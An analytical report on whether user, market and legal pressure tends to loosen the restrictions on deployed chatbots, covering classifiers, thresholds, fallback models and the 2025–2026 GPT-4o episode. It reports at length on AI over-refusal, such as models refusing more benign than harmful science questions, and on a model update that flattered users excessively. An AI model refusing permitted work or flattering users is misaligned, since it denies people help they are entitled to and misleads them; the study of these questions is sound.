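# Why pressure on deployed AI restrictions may favor loosening over tightening

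## What a restriction on a deployed chatbot is and how it changes

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively) do not let them answer every request. A restriction is any limit a developer places on what a released system will do, for whom, or in which situations. Some restrictions concern catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, and others depend on the user's age.

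Developers keep changing these limits after release. Loosening a restriction means letting the system answer more of the requests that might cause harm, and tightening it means letting the system answer fewer. Users, business customers, rival companies, courts and governments all press for changes. Whether that pressure favors loosening depends partly on where the limits are applied and whom they stop.

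### The layers

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers show the model examples of requests to refuse, or reward it for refusing them, until it declines similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the common methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) and treats their reliability as an open question. Training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links these refusals to shallow cues, and finds that the stock refusal sentence in the training examples is a significant cause. A model with this fault may refuse to explain how to kill a stalled computer program because of the word "kill".

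OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, describing the behavior it trains its models toward. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule forbids helping with a bomb, while the norm against abuse is a default, so the model can mock a user who asks for it.

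Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that run alongside the model, check requests or answers, and block those they classify as risky. On its Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as the company explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

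Most refusals seem to come from the model itself, but other parts of the product may add some restriction. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts each. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time, a separate filter blocked the request in 2% of cases, and nearly all the other refusals came from the models themselves. But the study used the programming interface (API) that software developers use, and ordinary users may meet more restriction. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT with 100 sensitive statements through both the API and the public chat website. An automated judge found moderation in 18% of website answers for both products, compared with 9% of API answers for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The exact figures are shaky because the automated judges often disagreed with the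 human annotators about moderation. However, a separately trained classifier found a gap in the same direction, which suggests that some of the restriction comes from the product rather than the model.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system can pass it to a less capable model to answer, an arrangement called fallback. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends flagged biology questions to the weaker Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Neither fallback model answers attempts to extract Fable 5's hidden reasoning.

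The remaining layers depend more on who the user is than on what they ask. Usage policies are written rules for customers. According to OpenAI's 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, its platform safety teams write these rules, monitor how people use the products and act against violators. Age limits add safeguards for users under 18. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as high risk. Both companies also run programs that give vetted professionals access with fewer limits.

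### Changing a layer without a new model

The fastest way to change a restriction is to edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. After an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users excessively, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

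Classifiers allow finer adjustment. A typical classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. The developer can set this threshold to produce a desired refusal rate. In experiments for the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

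A developer can also change what a classifier blocks by changing the rules it learns. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It then produced new training data from the rewritten rules and retrained the classifier, leaving Fable 5 itself unchanged. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

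OpenAI has shortened the process further with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which reasons from a written policy to a judgment. Staff can update the policy in production faster than they could retrain a classifier. In its introduction to a public version of the tool, OpenAI says it often starts new models on stricter policies. Before Astra's release, the company likewise expected its safeguards "to create more friction than we ultimately intend", and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it promised to keep calibrating them. If a developer deliberately launches with strict restrictions and relaxes them as it learns, a run of loosenings after release may reflect that plan rather than outside pressure.

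The developer's servers handle fallback by routing requests to a substitute model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, business customers who accept the default routing receive the company's current choice of substitute for each category of refusal, and they do not need to edit their own software when that choice changes. Retraining the main model is slower. OpenAI tries to write its Model Spec zero to three months ahead of present behavior and acknowledges that training may lag behind it, so a published rule can change before the chatbot's behavior does.

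Warmth, flattery and pushback (a model's readiness to contradict the user) fit awkwardly among these layers because they are ways of behaving rather than rules about content. OpenAI handles them mostly as defaults. This report includes them because developers have changed them for safety and then given way to the same sort of pressure that content rules face. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and began making GPT-5 warmer.

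### Who decides

OpenAI says that anyone at the company may propose a change to the Model Spec and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. A separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers the gravest dangers. Under its April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a major release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group. This arrangement may not last, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

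Formal procedure of this kind covers documents and launches better than small adjustments. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI commits to presenting material changes in the framework to board-level bodies and publishing its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI makes no such commitment for changing a single classifier's threshold. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts about the new biology rules, but did not state in its announcement who gave the final approval.

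Even where a process exists, safety staff do not always prevail. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, some expert testers told the company that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Trials with users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update. In a later account, it described that decision as "the wrong call."

### Two errors, and the margin between them

A classifier fails when the system blocks a harmless request (a false positive, or over-refusal) or answers a harmful one (a false negative).

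Requests to a chatbot can be placed on a line from plainly harmless on the left to plainly harmful on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary somewhere between. Harmless and harmful requests overlap in the middle, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question about a pathogen. If the developer moves the boundary left, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Moving it right does the reverse. In June 2026, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier against one known bypass. The new version stopped that technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding work more often.

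The trade-off applies only to a classifier of a given quality. A better one can block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Such a change is a refinement rather than a loosening. Cunningham and colleagues report a system that flags 0.05% of real traffic, where its predecessor refused 0.38%, and that also resisted deliberate attacks better. A system can also sort requests badly. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the benign questions and only 54.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 did much better but still refused 26.0% of the benign ones. These rates come from science test questions, not everyday traffic, but a system that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones gains very little safety from its refusals.

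It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a restriction has been loosened or refined. Anthropic reported that its August 2026 biology update reduced fallbacks by 85%. It gave no comparable figure for misses, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use content can serve good or bad ends). Without false negative rates from before and after the update, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate sorting and how much from a more permissive threshold.

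Some false positives are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway because a few might not be. In cybersecurity, Anthropic classifies requests to build a chain of software exploits as harmful, and requests to find security flaws, which could help a defender or an attacker, as ambiguous. It blocks both kinds, and the safety margin extends the block to requests that are more likely to be harmless than either.

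The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to slip past the safeguards, because the requests slightly past the boundary were already very unlikely to do harm. It gives far less protection against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior at once, and Anthropic relies on other defenses as well. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it began by blocking almost everything. It did this to avoid holding the whole model back for weeks or months while the classifier improved.

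### Whom a restriction stops

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one, even though it is working properly. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

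Suppose the developer loosens the threshold so that the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It now blocks about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 9,999, but lets through ten harmful ones instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the nine additional requests could do, which is little if they produce rude jokes but serious if they produce usable steps toward a pathogen.

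The figure of 100 harmful requests in a million is hypothetical, and the result depends on it. At these error rates, harmful requests would have to make up 1% of traffic, a hundred times the share assumed here, for half of the blocked requests to be harmful. A better classifier would block fewer harmless requests, but most blocked requests could still be harmless. A system that flagged only 0.05% of traffic, the rate Cunningham and colleagues reached, would block 500 requests in a million. Only 100 of the million are harmful, so at least 400 of the blocked requests would be harmless.

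Where harmful requests are rare, most people who run into a restriction have done nothing wrong. A blocked user is far more likely to be a nurse asking about a toxic dose, or a programmer debugging her own code, than an attacker. Counting people instead of requests probably makes the imbalance larger, since one determined attacker may send hundreds of harmful requests, while an ordinary user may be wrongly blocked only once or twice.

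## What the claim of asymmetry says, and a model of it

Since most of the people a restriction stops meant no harm, most complaints about it come from people with a fair grievance. The argument that pressure favors loosening starts there. In full, it has seven premises:

1. A wrongly blocked user notices at once and knows whom to blame, while the people a restriction protects mostly never learn of the danger.
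2. Heavy users meet restrictions most often and complain more than others.
3. Refusals lower the figures by which a company judges its product, such as the share of users who carry on a conversation.
4. A dissatisfied user can move to a rival's chatbot.
5. A harm that a restriction prevents leaves nothing for the company to count.
6. Developers adjust restrictions in response to the costs that reach them.
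7. The opposing forces, mainly lawsuits, scandals and governments, are weaker than all this together.

The argument could still hold in a weaker form without, for example, the premise about rivals or the one about metrics, but it depends on the last two premises. If developers kept to their safety policies regardless of pressure, it would have no effect. And one lawsuit can outweigh many complaints, so even a long list of pressures toward loosening does not show whether the net pressure favors loosening.

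### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who accepts all seven premises could still mean any of four claims by "asymmetry", none of which entails the next. The pressure claim is that the forces pushing a developer toward loosening are stronger than those pushing it toward tightening. The frequency claim is that loosenings outnumber tightenings. The drift claim is that net drift, the sum of all changes weighted by size, is toward permissiveness. The excess claim is that the system ends up more permissive than it should be.

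Pressure need not produce frequent loosening, because a developer can resist it or give in before release. If a developer foresees the complaints and launches with the restrictions it expects to end up with, those restrictions don't change after release, even though pressure determined them.

Frequent loosenings also don't have to add up to drift. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of a fixed set of borderline requests. Over a year, its developer loosens the restriction ten times, by one percentage point each time, and tightens it once, by 12 points. The chatbot ends the year stricter than it began, refusing 42% of the requests.

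Counts have other weaknesses. A company can make the same change in ten steps or all at once, and a one-point change in the refusal rate matters more on some subjects than on others. A count that relies on company announcements may also miss more changes in one direction than in the other. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to reproduce Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 refused 1.2% of them, compared with 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less, but it did not announce the jumps in refusals about Israel and abortion that the researchers saw within weeks.

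Drift toward permissiveness does not show that a system has become too permissive, because it may have started out too strict. Conversely, a chatbot that launches with almost no limits may still be too permissive after a year in which every change tightened it.

### The threshold model

Judging the excess claim requires a standard for how strict a restriction ought to be. Decision theory offers a simple one. A request has probability p of being harmful. Answering a harmful request costs society H, blocking a harmless one costs B, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the chatbot answers, the expected cost is pH. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which gives the rule that society should block when

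p > B / (B + H).

The rule is standard. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version for automated decisions between two categories, and pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. *How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates the medical version with a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat once she thinks a streptococcal infection is likely enough.

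If B is 1 and H is 999, one harmful answer does as much damage as 999 mistaken blocks, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Society should then block a request that has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, even though 499 of every 500 such requests are innocent. A high proportion of mistaken blocks therefore does not prove that a restriction is too strict.

A company does not bear all of these costs itself. Let a be the share of B that reaches the developer, through complaints, cancelled subscriptions and lost business. Let h be the share of H that reaches it, through lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation. A developer that minimizes its own costs blocks when

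p > aB / (aB + hH).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by h shows that the threshold depends on the two shares only through their ratio, a/h. A developer that bears 1% of the harm and 1% of the loss from mistaken blocks therefore chooses the same threshold that society would. A developer is too permissive only if it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the loss from mistaken blocks, so it isn't enough to show that AI companies bear little of the harm they might cause.

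| Who sets the threshold | a | h | a/h | Blocks when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, or a developer with equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A developer that bears mostly the cost of blocking | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 4.8% |
| A developer that bears mostly the cost of harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

If a request has a 2% chance of being harmful, answering it causes society about 20 in harm on average, and blocking it causes a loss of about 1, so blocking is better for society. The developer in the table's second row bears 1% of the harm, or about 0.2, and half the loss from blocking, or about 0.5, so it answers the request.

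The developer in the bottom row makes the opposite mistake. It would block practically any request that looked riskier than average, including many that society would want it to answer. In the earlier example, the average risk was 0.01%, or 100 harmful requests in a million. The developer's share of the harm could even exceed 1, if the company lost more from a scandal or a government order than everyone else lost from the harm.

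The direction of the tilt is an empirical question about a and h, and may differ by product or kind of harm. Part of a is measurable. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after the same chatbot happened to refuse or to answer nearly identical prompts. In about half of the cases that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. It had no clear effect in the rest. Measuring h is much harder, because someone must first trace a harm to a chatbot.

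### What the threshold model leaves out

The model assigns every harmful request the same cost. Elkan notes that costs can vary from case to case. For example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. Costs vary enormously across requests to a chatbot, so each kind of request needs its own threshold. A company could be too permissive about one subject and too strict about another, in which case an overall verdict on its restrictions would mean little.

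The formula also assumes that the developer knows p and that p and H are independent. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on the medical version of the rule, separately treats cases where probabilities and outcomes are not independent. Chatbots are probably such a case. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology work look like ordinary research. If so, the most damaging requests may be among those that look safest, and a developer that used one average value of H would block too few of them.

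Some users try again after a block, and Kireyev attributes one anomalous result to users who kept repeating the refused request. When a weaker model answers instead, a mistaken block matters less, which lowers B and justifies a stricter threshold. H should include only the harm that the answer adds to what the person could have done anyway, so an answer that is easy to get elsewhere has a low H, even if it sounds alarming. For example, when Anthropic examined a reported bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, it found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same software flaws.

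Some of a developer's staff care about harm that will never cost the company anything, and in the model that concern has the same effect as a higher h. The possibility of bankruptcy lowers h, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For a large enough catastrophe, h therefore shrinks as the damage grows. The excess claim may then be most plausible for the gravest harms, unless companies or governments handle those harms under separate rules.

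For the question of drift, the model's most important omission is time. With a and h fixed, the developer sets its threshold once and never moves it, so the model can produce a system that is too permissive from the first day, but not drift. Drift requires something to change after release. The ratio a/h might rise, for example because a rival appears, or the developer might have misjudged its costs at launch and be learning what they are. A company that underestimated the cost of annoying its users can find out within days, whereas one that underestimated the harm of its answers may not find out for years. Corrections toward loosening would then come sooner, even if the original errors were equally likely in both directions.

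### The strict-launch confound

Suppose a developer bears both costs in full, so that the best threshold for it is also the best for society, 0.1%. At launch it does not know how well its classifier works. It can lift a mistaken block later but cannot take back a usable recipe for a pathogen, so it launches with a threshold of 0.01% and raises it to 0.1% in nine equal steps as its confidence grows.

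An observer would count nine loosenings and no tightenings, and correctly report a net drift toward permissiveness. But the pressures were balanced throughout and the final threshold is exactly right, so caution at launch is enough to produce this drift.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives afterwards. It also described this plan to Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Because Anthropic had announced the later relaxations in advance, they are poor evidence that users forced the company to make them.

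A company may plan to relax its restrictions because it knows users will not tolerate them for long, or it may have launched strictly only because it feared a government. Both explanations predict loosening after a strict launch, so observing it does not help to choose between them.

The point where loosening stops is more informative. If a developer keeps loosening beyond the target it named at launch, or becomes more permissive than it was with earlier models of similar ability, the original plan no longer explains the changes. The pressure claim can also be checked against developers that launch with few limits and plan to add more. If the claim is right, they should have trouble carrying out that plan.

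### Telling a refinement from a loosening

Fewer refusals can also mean that a classifier is sorting harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic described its August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier as a reduction in false positives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported the same update as a loosening. Someone tallying changes would therefore record the update as better sorting or as a loosening depending on which account they used.

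A later change to cybersecurity safeguards shows how the categories can mix. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, "in part" because users may now ask the model to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The company had previously blocked such requests. This part of the update is a loosening, because the rule changed and the model now answers more requests that might cause harm. It may still have been sensible, since defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. The 60% figure does not separate the effect of the new rule from that of a more accurate classifier.

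To separate the two, a tester has to give the system the same sets of harmless and harmful requests before and after the change, and compare the error rates on each set.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | No more than before | Refinement |
| Fewer | More | Loosening, possibly with some refinement |
| More | Fewer | Tightening, possibly with some refinement |
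| More | No fewer than before | More blocking and no gain in safety |

In the mixed cases, a tester who can measure both versions at several thresholds can check whether the new version misses fewer harmful requests than the old one at the same rate of mistaken blocks. Outsiders can rarely do this, because the developer controls the threshold.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three variants, which differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received all 141 prompts five times. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of the benign variants rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals of the most sensitive variants stayed at 100%.

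The researchers summarize such results with Youden's J, the refusal rate on the sensitive prompts minus the refusal rate on the benign ones. A system that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Claude's score fell from 0.67 to 0.23. J is generally a doubtful guide to policy, because it gives the two rates equal weight however serious each kind of error is. That hardly matters here, because one rate got worse and the other did not change, so Opus 4.7 did worse on this test under any values of B and H.

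That is the table's bottom row, the reverse of a refinement, and someone who looked only at refusal rates would have recorded a safety improvement. Opus 4.5 already refused every sensitive prompt, though, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement on harder prompts, such as disguised requests. The sensitive prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not clearly right.

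Comparisons between models point to the same weakness in figures that report only one kind of error. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 downloadable models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. These comparisons don't show the effects of updating a single model, and shifting the threshold of a single classifier does reduce one error while increasing the other. But an update often changes both the classifier and the threshold, and then we can tell very little about safety from the refusal rate alone.

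### What would count for and against the claim

The pressure claim predicts that developers are quicker to correct errors that block too much than errors that allow too much. The best evidence would be pairs of these errors that did similar social harm. If companies consistently corrected the excessive block sooner, that would support the claim, and if they corrected both equally fast, that would weaken it somewhat. Counting complaints is a poor substitute, because a developer can ignore many angry posts but act on a single letter from a regulator.

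To test the frequency claim, one would want a complete record of changes, including unannounced ones, with refinements and planned relaxations listed separately. Developers have such records, but outsiders mostly do not. The claim would hold if loosenings still outnumbered tightenings in that record, though it would be much less interesting if the loosenings occurred only in the months after strict launches.

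The drift claim should be put to the same two-sided test over several years. A lasting rise in the share of harmful requests that systems answer would support the claim, while a flat or falling share would be evidence against it. The existing evidence is incomplete and mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 adversarial prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and gave more harmful answers. According to the paper's summary figures, the newer models in the other two families, Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen, gave fewer harmful answers than their predecessors.

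Drift in two of four families does not establish a general drift, and the size of the changes is uncertain. For GPT, Claude and Pixtral, the paper's rates for individual models imply larger shifts than its summary figures do, while for Qwen they imply almost no change. The study also compares successive models, not changes to one model after release. Every prompt was adversarial, so the study cannot show whether users got fewer mistaken blocks in exchange. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, used only encyclopedia text, so they can detect new false positives but not new false negatives.

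The excess claim is the hardest to test because it requires estimates of B and H from someone other than the developer. The relevant requests are those near the boundary, which a slightly stricter system would have blocked. If answering them does more harm than good, the system is too permissive. An average over all traffic would hide this, since nearly all requests are harmless and lie far from the boundary.

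The threshold model also makes a prediction that can be tested without knowing how strict restrictions should be. Restrictions should loosen most where mistaken blocks are expensive for the company and harms are hard to trace, as with disinformation. They should hold or tighten where an identifiable victim can sue. If restrictions loosened at the same pace in both kinds of area, the developer's share of the costs would be a poor explanation, and the cause would more likely be better classifiers or changed opinions about what is dangerous.

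## Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits and vocal heavy users

Users who complain to a company may differ from those who don't. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups press their interests while others stay silent. Someone who campaigns for a shared interest bears the full burden of her effort but receives only a share of the gain. Small groups with large stakes therefore tend to organize more readily than large groups with small stakes.

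Suppose a company's policy costs its customers $1 million in total, and a campaign to reverse it would cost $50,000. If ten firms bear the loss equally, each would gain $100,000 from a reversal, so any one of them would profit by paying for the whole campaign. If a million people bear it equally, each would gain one dollar. The group would still gain twenty times what the campaign cost, but no member has a reason to pay for it, and those who don't contribute also get the dollar if the others succeed. Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem mainly through coercion or "selective incentives", which are benefits that only participants receive, such as insurance that a trade union offers its members.

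According to the argument that pressure favors loosening, a restriction hurts a small group of blocked users enough to make them complain, but makes each member of the much larger public only slightly safer.

### Where restrictions fit in Wilson's table

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this idea to predict the politics of a policy from whether its costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether its benefits go to a few or to many. AI restrictions can fall into any of the four resulting combinations.

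| Wilson's name | Costs | Benefits | Example of a restriction | Who is likely to organize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial politics | Concentrated | Diffuse | Blocking research on pathogens | Blocked researchers |
| Majoritarian politics | Diffuse | Diffuse | Refusing crude jokes | Hardly anyone |
| Client politics | Diffuse | Concentrated | Refusing to reproduce song lyrics | Music publishers |
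| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Making a chatbot less warm toward dependent users | Attached users and bereaved families |

The argument that pressure favors loosening depends on AI restrictions belonging in the top row. Wilson called the politics of such policies entrepreneurial because they usually need an entrepreneur, someone who rouses public support for them, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Without such a person, a policy's opponents may be the only organized side. Some AI restrictions fit this description well. A biologist whose work is blocked by a classifier every day has good reason to complain, as did the software developers who objected to Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

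Many restrictions do not concentrate their costs on a few users. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier blocked 9,999 harmless ones. If each block took a minute of the user's time, users lost about 167 hours in total, but hardly anyone lost enough to write to the company. For most blocked users the costs are as diffuse as the benefits, so Olson's argument predicts little organized pressure from either side. Where a restriction protects a few copyright owners and slightly inconveniences everyone else, his argument predicts pressure to tighten.

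Some of the people restrictions are meant to protect are also few and identifiable. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A bereaved family has an enormous stake and can sue without first organizing anyone else. But families are in this position only after a safeguard has failed or was missing. Organized support for a restriction therefore tends to come late, and a restriction that works well may never attract any.

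Olson's argument thus gives a reason to expect loosening only when a restriction burdens a few people heavily and protects everyone a little.

### Voice, and why heavy users supply most of it

Olson wrote mainly about organizations such as unions and farm lobbies, but a chatbot user can complain without joining one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can either leave (exit) or stay and try to change what the firm does, for example by complaining (voice). Customers are more likely to use voice when leaving is difficult and they think the firm might listen.

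Heavy users have more occasions to complain. If a chatbot wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 requests a day is wrongly blocked about once a day. Someone who sends five a week is wrongly blocked about once every 20 weeks, and may have forgotten the previous time by then. Heavy users also lose more when a chatbot changes, and find it harder to leave, because they have built habits and working methods around it.

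Heavy users may also mind changes more than other users do, though the evidence for this is weak. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the rest came from a random sample. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported only slightly more distress. The survey was a voluntary pop-up, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. If heavy users do make most of the complaints, it is more likely because they run into more problems and have more to lose.

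Olson's problem remains even though posting a complaint takes only about a minute. Suppose a user would pay $500 to have a discontinued model back, and her post raises the chance of that by one in 100,000. Her expected gain is half a cent, which is less than a minute of most people's time is worth. If she posts anyway, she probably gets something out of posting itself, such as relief or sympathy. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense. They are available to people who are angry or grieving, but hardly at all to someone who is mildly glad that a chatbot refuses to help with poisonings. Easy posting therefore makes it easier to complain, but it doesn't make the two sides equally vocal.

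### How users won GPT-4o back and then lost it

The best-documented case of user complaints leading an AI company to change a decision concerns a model's warmth rather than its refusals. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

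The removal was only partly a safety measure. According to Willison, one of OpenAI's aims with GPT-5 was to spare users a confusing choice of models. But GPT-5 also flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Users whom OpenAI moved to it therefore got a more restrictive system, whatever the reason for the move.

Users objected immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes. The user who wrote it said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Other users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. The complaints therefore carried some threat that more users would leave.

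On August 8, about a day after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting for older models. On August 12, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the standard menu on all paid plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. GPT-5 remained the default, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

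OpenAI then moved toward both tightening and loosening. In September, it said it might route sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen, so GPT-4o users could be switched to another model in the middle of an emotional exchange. In October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and it offered customers a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present this as accommodating users who had found GPT-5 cold.

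On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered much of what people had missed. Supporters campaigned again, and during a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

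Quiroz-Gutierrez converted the 0.1% figure to about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the true number may have been several times higher. The percentage also appears to count all users, although only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, the share among those who had the choice would have been 2%. Users also had to pick the model from a menu, and many who mildly preferred it may not have bothered.

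### Two readings of the outcome

The case can support the claim that pressure favors loosening. A small share of ChatGPT's users got a public promise of a reversal in about a day, with no sign of a formal review. They kept the model for six more months, and OpenAI said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which everyone else used too. People who had benefited from GPT-5's greater caution seem unlikely to have organized as quickly to defend it.

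However, the campaigners eventually lost access to GPT-4o. The first concession was also easy for OpenAI to make, because it only had to offer an existing model to paying customers, while most people still had the stricter model. Even during the reprieve, OpenAI tightened restrictions on GPT-4o users by routing some of their conversations to other models.

The timing of the protest also suggests that the loudest group does not always win. Wu tracked posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. Posting spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI gave way, and rose even higher around the model's retirement in February 2026, when OpenAI did not. By February the company had a successor it considered warm enough, and most of the users who might have backed the complaint had moved to it. The August protest was probably also broader, because it included people who wanted their working methods back but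 had no special affection for the model. The protest seems to have worked when it came from a wide range of paying customers and failed when it came only from the committed users who remained.

The most lasting effect may therefore have been on the later models, where the evidence is weakest. Added warmth counts as a loosening only if it brings back some of the danger, such as flattering users' delusions or missing signs of a crisis. OpenAI said feedback had changed personality, creative work and customization, none of which has to make a model less safe.

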